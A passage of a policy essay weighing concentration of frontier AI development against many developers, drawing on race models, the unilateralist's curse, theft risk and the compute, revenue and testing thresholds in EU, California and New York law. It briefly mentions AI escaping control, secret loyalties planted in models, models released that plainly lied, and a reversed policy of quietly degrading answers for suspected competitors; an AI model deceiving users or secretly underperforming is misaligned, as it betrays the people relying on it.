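or at complete safety if this is greater than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), so it rises with the number of teams and their enmity and falls as skill becomes more important.

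If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every capability, the best team wins and needs to be only just reckless enough to stay ahead. Its safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5:

| What teams know | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 6, two teams | *μ* = 6, five teams |
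|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The researchers were surprised that information also tends to increase the danger. It is always at least as safe for teams to know nobody's capability, including their own, as to know only their own or everyone's. Which of the latter two cases is safer depends on how hostile the teams are to each other (*e*) and how much capability matters relative to risk-taking (*μ*).

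AI developers in 2026 know a good deal about one another because outsiders test their released models and publish the scores. Their situation is closest to the bottom row, where only the gap between the two leaders affects safety. In the model, an extra team adds danger by making a close finish more likely. A startup that is certain to stay far behind doesn't make one more likely, so excluding every startup while OpenAI and Anthropic remained equally advanced would not reduce this risk. Merging the two leaders might help a great deal, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams as one remedy, along with building trust.

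The model probably overstates the pressure to hurry, because it assumes a single race whose winner takes everything. If rivals can catch up within months, coming first is worth less. The model also leaves out customers and regulators, who might reward a careful team.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even groups that are neither careless nor in a hurry can cause harm, because somebody will misjudge what is good for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine *N* people who could each take some action alone and who all want the common good. Each estimates the action's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is *V*, which is negative, and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of them acts is

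1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

The *n*-group formula also applies here, with misjudgement in place of catastrophe. Suppose the true value of an action is −1 and people's errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person would act wrongly 16% of the time, at least one of four people about half the time, and at least one of ten 82% of the time. A real example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other landowners could have done the same but had not.

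For AI, the clearest case is publishing the weights of a dangerous model. One developer who thinks the benefits outweigh the risks can publish them even if all the others disagree. Reducing the number of capable developers from fifty to four would help, but under the probability model there is still an even chance that one of the four gets it wrong.

A rule for making decisions together can reduce risk more than a further cut in the number of developers. With five developers acting separately, the chance of a mistake is 58%. If they held a majority vote and kept to it, a mistake would require at least three of them to be wrong at once, which happens about 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention a precedent from biology, in which American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA and resumed it under common guidelines after a conference at Asilomar the next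 year. A few labs could probably agree on such a rule more easily than many could, which is a better argument for having few developers than the formula alone.

People can also correct for the curse without talking to one another, by acting only when their estimate of the action's value is well above zero. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the curse is not inherent in collective action. But people excited about their own AI model may not be good at discounting their excitement.

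The historical record is a more serious objection. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. They also concede that a vote among officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on these concessions. But successes may be easier to remember than failures, and a good record with scientific heresies is weak evidence about releases that nobody can reverse.

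### Many builders in a vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

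Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone opposes, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel sure the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

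In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Asya Bergal (2020) applied the idea to AI. She worried that a very large number of people might be able to build dangerous human-level AI before anyone could build a safe version. She thought this most likely if safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, if software limits progress more than computing power does, if individuals' computing power grows quickly, and if organisations are bad at keeping secrets. Even if a safe system came first, it might not be able to protect people from unsafe ones that followed.

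Bergal based her reasoning on AI research in 2020, when large organisations made most of the progress and smaller teams soon reproduced it with far fewer resources. Open-weight developers were still only months behind in 2026. But the evidence on training methods fits her second condition poorly, because the largest gains seem to need large computers. Her scenario depends most on whether safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, which remains unsettled.

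If she is right, modest cuts in the number of groups would do little to reduce the risk. Bostrom estimates that if a technology made mass destruction easy, halving the number of people who want to cause it would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%. We do not know whether devastation would take one such person, a hundred or a hundred thousand. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering three powers of ten, halving the number of these people makes a difference in about 10% of cases (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 3). Over six powers of ten, it makes a difference in 5%. The same reasoning applies to halving the number of malicious groups with a dangerous model.

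Bostrom is more hopeful about the early years of a technology, when only specialists with special equipment can use it. He suggests that a few closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that their customers don't need to own a machine. A lab that offers a model over the internet and keeps the weights is already in much the same position as those providers.

He also describes a danger that involves only a few powerful actors. If nuclear submarines had been easy to track, each Cold War superpower might have had a strong reason to strike first. Two or three AI labs in a race could face a similar problem, and having so few labs would not solve it.

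### Racing, theft and inspection

Supporters of concentration expect less racing, fewer sites to protect and fewer developers to inspect. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined the most extreme version, a single Western project in which only one organisation does pretraining.

Such a project would have no Western rival. But teams inside it might still compete, and governments could use regulation to restrain a race between several projects. Competition can also push developers to examine one another's systems, publish safety research or sell safer products. There is little evidence for this last effect. One reader of the essay answered that labs had shared little safety research that mattered for their products. In 2025 the same reader pointed out that companies had released models that plainly lied and customers had used them anyway because they were more capable.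 Davidson agreed that this counted slightly against his view.

A single project might also reduce racing between the United States and China. If it pooled all Western chips and got further ahead, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing its lead. Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons this might not work. China could pool its own chips, and perhaps do so more efficiently. A large government project could be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would be hard to pause. The Manhattan Project supports this last worry. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Nazi Germany would get an atomic bomb, and, as Bostrom notes, they continued working after Germany was defeated.

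A single project also has fewer security systems that could fail, and the government would probably help guard it. A reader of the essay gave an example in which spies have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. If there were three projects and the spies divided their effort, their chance against each might fall to 33%, but they would have a 70% chance of succeeding against at least one. For the three projects together to be as safe as the single one, each would have to reduce the spies' chance to about 21%.

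However, governments could provide or require strong security at several companies. A single project might also attract earlier and more determined attacks, so Davidson and Hadshar think centralising would do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China. For example, the Manhattan Project was a single, secret government programme, but Soviet spies got into it. According to Bostrom, the Soviet Union would have had an atomic bomb within another year or two without the spies.

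The quality of security may matter as much as the number of sites. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Labs below it would be easy targets even if there were only five of them.

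The most straightforward argument is that fewer developers would be easier to inspect. Belfield thinks regulators could focus on the five to ten biggest companies, each of which trains a frontier model only once or twice a year. Many steps in the AI supply chain have just one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. But high costs had already concentrated the industry he describes, and inspectors can take advantage of that without keeping anyone else out. Belfield also acknowledges that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken his whole plan.

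AI Impacts argues that merging competitors might reduce racing, but that one company should not control the whole supply chain, a condition other supporters of mergers often leave out. In its example, separate companies make the chips, write the operating systems, collect the data, train the base models and adapt them for use. Because none has a competitor, any of the five could slow the others if it became alarmed. Competition law, by contrast, is usually stricter about mergers between rivals than about mergers with suppliers.

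Bostrom and colleagues would recognise this as another form of the unilateralist's curse, in which one member of a group can block something the rest want. If any of five companies can obstruct the others, the most nervous one determines how fast they all move. Erring on the side of delay may be right for a technology that might cause a catastrophe, though it would also slow down protective uses.

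### Concentrated power

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, because it would give a few people too much power. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best models widely or cheaply, which would weaken everyone else relative to it. It would also work more closely with the US government, since there is only one president to deal with, and the two would be less able to restrain each other.

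Inspection might suffer as well, because few experts outside the project would know enough to expose wrongdoing. Its leaders could more easily give an AI system a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve the interests of its developers or some small faction. Davidson and Hadshar think all this raises the risk of a coup and possibly a permanent dictatorship. Rules could require the project to share its models or limit its right to lobby, but they ask what would make it obey once it had become so powerful, whereas competitors have to keep selling good products to survive.

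They hold this view loosely, and they criticise certainty on the other side more sharply: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn’t be." They also reject the argument that a single project is inevitable and people might as well help design a good one. Rising costs favour fewer projects but won't necessarily leave only one. If the revenue from human-level AI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. To stop one company getting too far ahead, governments could make it sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best.

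### Replies to Davidson and Hadshar

Their conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control, which they put below 10%. Concentrated human power is a problem only if humans keep control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that centralising would cut the risk of losing control by a quarter and raise the risk of dictatorship by five percentage points. If the risk of losing control starts at 8%, centralising lowers it by two points, which is less than the increase in the risk of dictatorship. If it starts at 40%, centralising lowers it by ten points, which is twice that increase. Two people who estimate the risk of losing control differently can therefore accept every other step of the argument and still disagree about the policy.

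In another reply, a reader compared each project that builds human-level AI to a draw from Bostrom's urn. A single dangerous AI may be enough to cause disaster, the reader argued, because destroying is easier than protecting. Humans are easy to kill, and a hostile AI may need only to threaten a few of them. On this view, more projects would mean more chances of disaster even without a race, and a safe AI that arrived three months before a dangerous one would not help much.

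Davidson answered that one good project might also make the others safer. It could share a method for keeping AI under control, or produce evidence of danger so clear that governments and rival companies had to respond. He would rather have five projects of which two solve the problem than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The reader doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. Davidson expected that having fewer projects would become safer once AI could design weapons able to end the world.

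Much of this depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, which may differ by field. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) predicts that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because it will make careful programming and constant monitoring cheap. Its prediction for biological weapons is less certain, and it presents restrictions on models there as a way to gain time. It also suggests that defenders could gain the advantage in many areas if they had far more computing power than attackers and used it well. If the advantage does differ by field, an extra AI developer might reduce the risk in one field and increase it in another.

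Critics also objected that strict regulation of several projects is itself a form of centralisation, since a central body would decide who may train what. Davidson disagreed, because a regulator that can refuse a training run does not own the resulting model. Davidson seems right about power, but the objection has some merit on safety, because it suggests that a good regulator could provide much of what people want from a single project.

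### From one project to a few large labs

Few people propose giving frontier AI to a single company, and the benefits and drawbacks change when the choice is between a few large labs and many startups. Limiting development to five labs would reduce competition less than a monopoly would, since the labs could still expose one another's mistakes and compete for customers. But it would also do less to reduce racing, which is the largest benefit of having fewer developers. If racing depends mostly on the leading labs, excluding startups would leave it almost unchanged.

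The argument about theft applies better, because thieves who want a frontier model would have fewer targets if fewer companies had one. But a startup whose model is no better than a free download doesn't add to this risk. Inspection also gets easier with each developer removed, but inspectors gain little if those developers are far behind.

Davidson later said that, after further conversations about racing, he still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. He didn't derive this from a model, and nobody seems to have good evidence on the best number. Risk may depend more on which developers remain than on how many.

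In 2026, critics of concentration mostly focused on the few labs that already existed. Konwinski objects that a handful of private companies are deciding who may work at the frontier and on what. His example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski's objection was that the company thought it was entitled to make that decision.

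He also argues from safety: "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." Medicine and aviation became safer, he writes, because many people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Bostrom describes an American nuclear test in 1954 that shows what can go wrong in a closed programme. The scientists expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody can know whether outside physicists would have found the error, and publishing the calculation would have helped other countries build the bomb. Similarly, outsiders can look for mistakes in a dangerous AI model only if they have access to it, and that access could also help some of them misuse it.

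The Windows on Theory essay, whose author is affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard, raises concerns about any measure that reduces competition between AI providers or reserves advanced AI for a chosen few, because the press, legislatures and courts will need strong models to keep watch on governments that use them. The essay accepts some restrictions, provided they are narrow and address specific, measurable risks. A ban on releasing models that can help design a pandemic might meet this standard, but a general ban on small developers would not.

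### Joint projects

Some proposals are meant to gain the benefits of concentration without leaving private companies in charge. Belfield favours a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would jointly carry out frontier training runs at well-guarded sites. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow if that went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. An international agency would monitor national rules, and countries without approved rules could not import advanced chips.

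Belfield thinks such a partnership would be more legitimate, secure and peaceful, and less open to misuse, than projects run by large technology companies or by one country. The need for chips would give governments a reason to join. But a partnership that absorbed all its rivals would be a single Western project, so Davidson and Hadshar's worry about power would apply to it too. Allied governments might restrain one another better than one government restrains itself, if they had real influence over a project that the United States would lead and largely supply.

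Davidson and Hadshar sketch a more limited version in which a central project would only pretrain models and test their safety. It would have to share near-frontier models with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Many companies could then compete for customers, while only one site would need the highest level of security for the most advanced models. The project, as the models' first owner, would still be very powerful, and the companies would depend on rules that a government could change.

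Konwinski proposes adding a large group instead of removing small ones. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a shared research organisation with enough computing power for academics to work at the frontier. He accepts that it could not match the biggest labs' budgets, but he hopes that having fewer resources would lead it to designs and safety methods that those labs overlook.

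### The atomic bomb, fusion and neglected ideas

If Christensen's account of how large organisations treat unusual projects applies to AI, concentrating research in a few labs would slow some ideas more than others. Customers already pay for models that write software, find security flaws and work for days without help. Concentration would probably not slow the development of these abilities much, even though they can be dangerous, because incumbents are good at developing what their customers want. It would be more likely to slow ideas without customers, which might include both Byrnes's brain-like AI and new ways of controlling AI.

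When a dangerous idea would arrive before its defence, slowing both by the same proportion delays the danger but lengthens the period without a defence. Bostrom recommends delaying dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, because the order of arrival matters. Suppose a dangerous method would arrive in five years and a defence against it in seven. If concentration makes both take one and a half times as long, they arrive after 7.5 and 10.5 years. The danger begins two and a half years later, but the period without a defence grows from two years to three.

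Readers of the Forethought essay argued over what history shows about centralised research. One thought that centralising would slow AI enormously. Another said that the Manhattan Project, which seems to be a counterexample, is a poor comparison because almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before. That slightly overstates the case, since Britain already had a project that the physicist Joseph Rotblat had helped to start. But the US government was mainly paying for work that hardly anyone else would have done, whereas AI already has many well-funded developers.

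Fusion power may be a closer analogy to AI. In the 1960s many groups were pursuing different designs and learning quickly. Then most of the money went to the tokamak, a large ring-shaped machine, and according to this argument progress became very slow. A sceptic replied that fusion was just hard. Startups began to do well only when better magnets, electronics and manufacturing became available, so funding may have become concentrated because progress was difficult, rather than the other way round. The response was that the new materials had only made the tokamak affordable for private investors, and that a much better design might exist which nobody had found because tokamaks had taken most of the funding for half a century.

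No one can test that last claim without finding the better design. For AI, the exchange raises the questions of whether unusual approaches lose their funding when research becomes concentrated, and whether those approaches would have worked. LeCun's departure from Meta may be an example of the first, and AMI Labs has yet to provide evidence on the second. However, Creanza found that the wave of American mergers around 1900 led to more breakthroughs, partly through corporate laboratories. A merged AI lab might speed up dangerous research in the same way.

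Large labs also have more money for safety research than almost any startup, and Konwinski does not name a safety method that these labs have overlooked. His argument is plausible, but so far it rests more on evidence from other industries than from AI.

### The dilemma in numbers

Concentrating frontier AI in large labs may fail to stop outsiders who need little computing power and be unnecessary for stopping those who need a lot. If Byrnes is right that a dangerous system can be trained on about ten chips, a rule reserving frontier AI for large labs would be nearly impossible to enforce. Bostrom points out that restricting materials does not work when the necessary ingredients are already everywhere. The general remedy he considers is to monitor everybody all the time, perhaps with cameras and microphones worn around the neck. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year,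 or less than 1% of world output.

Now suppose that dangerous capabilities need hundreds of thousands of chips, as frontier models do today. About five developers have that many. If each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. Six neolabs that are as careful as these developers, and each have a 10% chance of reaching the frontier, would raise that chance to 10.7%. Excluding them would reduce the risk by about one percentage point. If each neolab that reached the frontier had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, excluding them would reduce the overall risk from 20% to 9.6%. The case for exclusion therefore needs evidence that neolabs are much more dangerous than the labs that would remain, and their small size alone is not such evidence.

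Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to reach dangerous capabilities first and others later, which suggests a middle position between these two cases. Suppose that a thousand groups eventually get a capability and that each has a one-in-5,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. If they get it six months after the leading lab, the risk over the two years after the lab gets it is about 26%. If they get it a year after the lab, the risk over the same period is 18%. After that, the yearly risk is the same with either delay unless somebody has used the extra time to build defences.

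But excluding Western startups would hardly lengthen that delay, because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies and Amazon.

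## Where oversight should focus

A government can supervise AI developers without reserving the frontier for a few of them, but it still has to decide which ones to supervise. Its rules need a trigger, which is a fact about a model, a company or an action that brings a developer under them. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, and some have added company revenue. They could also use what a model can do in tests, how many chips someone has, or whether a developer publishes a model's weights. Or they could leave developers unregulated and instead control the later steps that turn a model's answer into harm, such as ordering DNA.

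### Thresholds in three laws

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI models to those that pose what it calls systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less, using criteria that include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data (*Annex XIII*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

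According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights.

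California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The definitions are worded almost identically in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the California law, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act.

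| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Stricter tier for large companies | None | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
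| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Both state laws cover catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish a short description of each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks. New York's fines apply only to the large developers and are unlikely to deter them, given that Anthropic was spending $1 million on compute about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

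The EU has started to use its powers. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

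The American laws are less secure. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026 that also makes large developers pay for independent audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But Congress may override all three states' laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such proposal in the House. Senate negotiators are working on another, which would let the federal government block the release of an unsafe model, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Senate bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the exact trigger was unknown.

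### Critics of compute thresholds

Compute is a convenient trigger for oversight because developers know roughly how much a training run will use before they start it, and large data centres are hard to hide. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, grants these advantages but doubts that they will last. He expects more models that are small, hidden, open-weight or cheaply improved from existing ones, and more training spread across many sites. He cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much in 2029 as a family car. Kembery admits that progress may stall before then. Much of the gain from better methods also seems to appear only in large training runs.

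Critics made similar complaints about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment summarises their argument that a fixed threshold could burden routine work while missing smaller, efficiently trained models with worrying capabilities. Kimi K2.5 is now a good example of a model that thresholds miss, because it nearly matched GPT-5 with training compute below the thresholds of all three laws.

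Regulators can adjust a compute threshold, but the right direction depends on which models they want to cover. Kembery cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every 8.4 months. At that rate, after three years a developer could do with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP what used to take 10²⁶, and a law would have to lower its threshold about twentyfold to keep covering every model above a fixed level of danger. But Epoch AI assumes in its middle scenario that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, or nearly a hundredfold in three years. If the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, its threshold would have to rise by that much.

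The EU and California both designed their laws to keep up with frontier models. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, so that the law's definition still fits models at the frontier. Raising a threshold would exempt some older models, including any that were still dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and require new legislation.

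If governments keep the current compute thresholds, they will have many more models to supervise. Epoch AI's middle projection is that about 30 notable models will exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or roughly one person for each of those models. The EU's own threshold is ten times lower, so the unit would have more models than that to cover.

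The cost to small firms depends on what the rules require above the compute threshold. In California, a startup that passes 10²⁶ operations has to publish a page or two about its model. In the EU, a startup that passes 10²⁵ has essentially the same duties as Google. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros, so a firm that can afford the training can probably afford the required tests too.

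### Companies instead of models

Another approach is to regulate companies, as the Carnegie Endowment's paper on large developers recommended. California and New York do this in part. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York first defined large developers by compute and later switched to revenue.

One reason to focus oversight on companies rather than individual models is that much of the danger comes from how a developer behaves, whichever model it is working on. California and New York require plans that explain how a company protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. Labs have their best models for months before the public does, and a rule that applies only once a model is released misses that period. Both states therefore also require large frontier developers to send officials a summary of their internal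 risk assessments, normally every three months.

It is also hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained all its new abilities in later training. A model can even do more without further training, as GPT-5.3 Codex did in the Lyptus study when it had a bigger token budget, and its training compute would not reflect that improvement. A company-based rule avoids these problems and places no burden on small firms, which know from their accounts that it doesn't apply to them.

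But revenue is a poor measure of a research company. SSI has raised billions of dollars and has no product to sell. If it trained a model with 10²⁷ operations, it would still be in the lower tier in both states. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from reaching the lower tier by moving its models into a small subsidiary. But an investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the company, and a minority shareholder usually doesn't.

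A threshold based on yearly spending would fit neolabs better. Reflection has agreed to pay $1.8 billion a year for chips alone. Lawmakers would have to define spending carefully, because Discovery Loop gets its computing from Google and its own accounts may show little of the cost. No revenue or spending threshold would cover Byrnes's researchers with toy models, so the case for regulating companies this way depends on large ones encountering the danger first.

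### Testing what models can do

Compute and revenue matter to regulators mainly as clues to what a model can do, so regulators might do better to test for dangerous abilities directly. They could test whether a model can break into a simulated network like AISI's Zero Energy, and impose strict duties on the developer of any model that succeeds. This would hold an efficient model like Kimi K2.5 to the same standard as an expensive one, and a harmless model would escape regulation however much compute went into it.

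EU law already allows this, since the Commission can designate a model based on its abilities. But officials can only test models they know about, and only after some training, when a thief or an employee may already have a copy. A poor test result doesn't prove that a model is safe either, since testers may not know why the model failed, as AISI found with GLM-5.2.

Running the tests is cheap. A long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 or less with the models whose costs AISI compared. The expensive part is hiring people who can design a test and interpret the result, which would be harder for a startup than for OpenAI. A public institute that tested small developers' models for free would solve much of this problem. Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the three senators negotiating the federal bill, wants developers to work with government experts on testing, but Stan reports that the negotiators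 disagree about who should run the tests.

### Chips and cloud services

Governments can also control the hardware by restricting exports of advanced chips, keeping a register of large data centres, or making cloud companies check who is renting thousands of chips and why. Such checks could reveal a large training run before it finishes, even if the developer has no revenue and never releases anything. They would also cover many companies that use chips for something else, such as choosing what people see on Instagram.

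Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe how a developer could avoid these checks by dividing one training run among several cloud companies, so that each saw only a modest job. Newer training methods make this easier because they can reduce communication between groups of chips by a factor of about 500. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet with updates exchanged only once every 38 minutes. Cloud companies could find such a run if they shared information about their customers, but Kryś and colleagues thought work on customer checks was going too slowly.

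A training run with no company in charge would be even harder to stop. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, was the first project to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations would take about 116 days. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's speed directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of calculation. Models trained with decentralised methods had also done worse than others of similar size, and nobody had managed a fully decentralised run.

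They still expect export controls to matter. The new methods change where the chips can be but not how many developers need, and the biggest companies can use the methods too. Chips also limit what people can do with a downloaded model, because running many copies takes a large cluster. That limit offers less protection against a single attack, since 14 rented H100s are enough to run Amazon's Ergo.

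Proving its identity to a cloud company would be a minor nuisance for a small firm in a friendly country, but a firm restricted by export rules, such as DeepSeek, may struggle to get enough chips.

### Published weights

California and New York count a model as deployed when its developer lets others copy or modify it, so a developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model must describe the model. The EU counts downloads as placing a model on the market. None of the three laws forbids publication. A stricter rule could require an outside test before release, or a delay like the one Z.ai chose when it gave GLM-5.3 to security partners first.

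Such a rule would address the fastest legal way for a capability to spread, and would apply at the last point when that spread can still be prevented. It would not cover closed models, stolen weights or anything already online. It would also be hard to apply across borders. If only the United States stopped publication, Amazon would have to comply, but Moonshot and DeepSeek could keep publishing.

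This rule would burden small firms more than any of the other rules would. Many of these firms cannot train a large model, so they build on a free one.

### Stopping harm downstream

A person who gets instructions for a virus from an AI model still has to make the virus. Companies that produce DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of known pathogens and check who is asking. An AI agent cannot exploit a software flaw that the owner has already fixed. These defences work the same way whether the attacker used a frontier model, a downloaded one or no AI.

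These defenses also have gaps. A laboratory with its own DNA synthesis machine doesn't need to place an order, and a new design may not resemble any pathogen on the list. Published software fixes can help attackers if users have not yet installed them, as Lee showed. Defenders also have to know which step to guard, and that may be impossible if an AI system is better than people at finding new routes.

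AI startups would pay almost nothing for downstream defences. The cost would fall on DNA companies, software makers, hospitals and anyone else with a network, and some of them are small too.

### Four groups

The table applies these triggers to four groups, the last of which is a small team that adapts a downloaded model on a rented server. The limits on spending and chips are only illustrations, and no law contains them.

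| Trigger | Large lab | Neolab with $1 billion and no revenue | Ten researchers with eight chips and a new method | Group modifying a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | Yes | Probably | No | Very unlikely |
| Over 10²⁶ operations (California, New York) | Yes | Possibly | No | No |
| Over $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | No | No |
| Over $100 million in yearly spending | Yes | Probably | No | No |
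| Dangerous ability in a test | Yes | If somebody tests it | If somebody tests it | If somebody tests it |
| Over 1,000 H100s | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Publishing weights | For its open models | If it publishes | If they publish | If it republishes |
| Downstream checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The large lab's newest models exceed both compute thresholds. It earns and spends billions and uses hundreds of thousands of chips. Government institutes already test its models and have found dangerous abilities in them. A rule on weights would affect only the models it gives away, like the one OpenAI released in 2025. Downstream checks would apply to its customers and to any of its own agents that got out of control.

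**The neolab.** Training with 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% of peak speed. The neolab can easily afford that, and would probably exceed the EU's threshold if it trained a language model. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, which is possible but would use a large share of its money. Without revenue, it stays out of the stricter tier in California and New York. It would probably spend over $100 million a year if it planned to use its $1 billion within a few years. Renting 1,000 H100s costs only $17.5 million a year, so it would almost certainly exceed the limit on chips. A test would reveal a dangerous ability only if the neolab allowed testing, and a secretive company may have nothing to submit for years. The rule on weights would apply to a neolab like Reflection but not to one that keeps its models private. Anyone who misused the neolab's model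 would still face the downstream checks.

Reflection's Beam is an example of a model near the EU's compute threshold. Its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its reinforcement learning then used at least 1.7 times as much chip time. If the chips did as much arithmetic per hour in both stages, the total was about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP or slightly more, roughly at the threshold. Chips usually do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning, which would put Beam below it.

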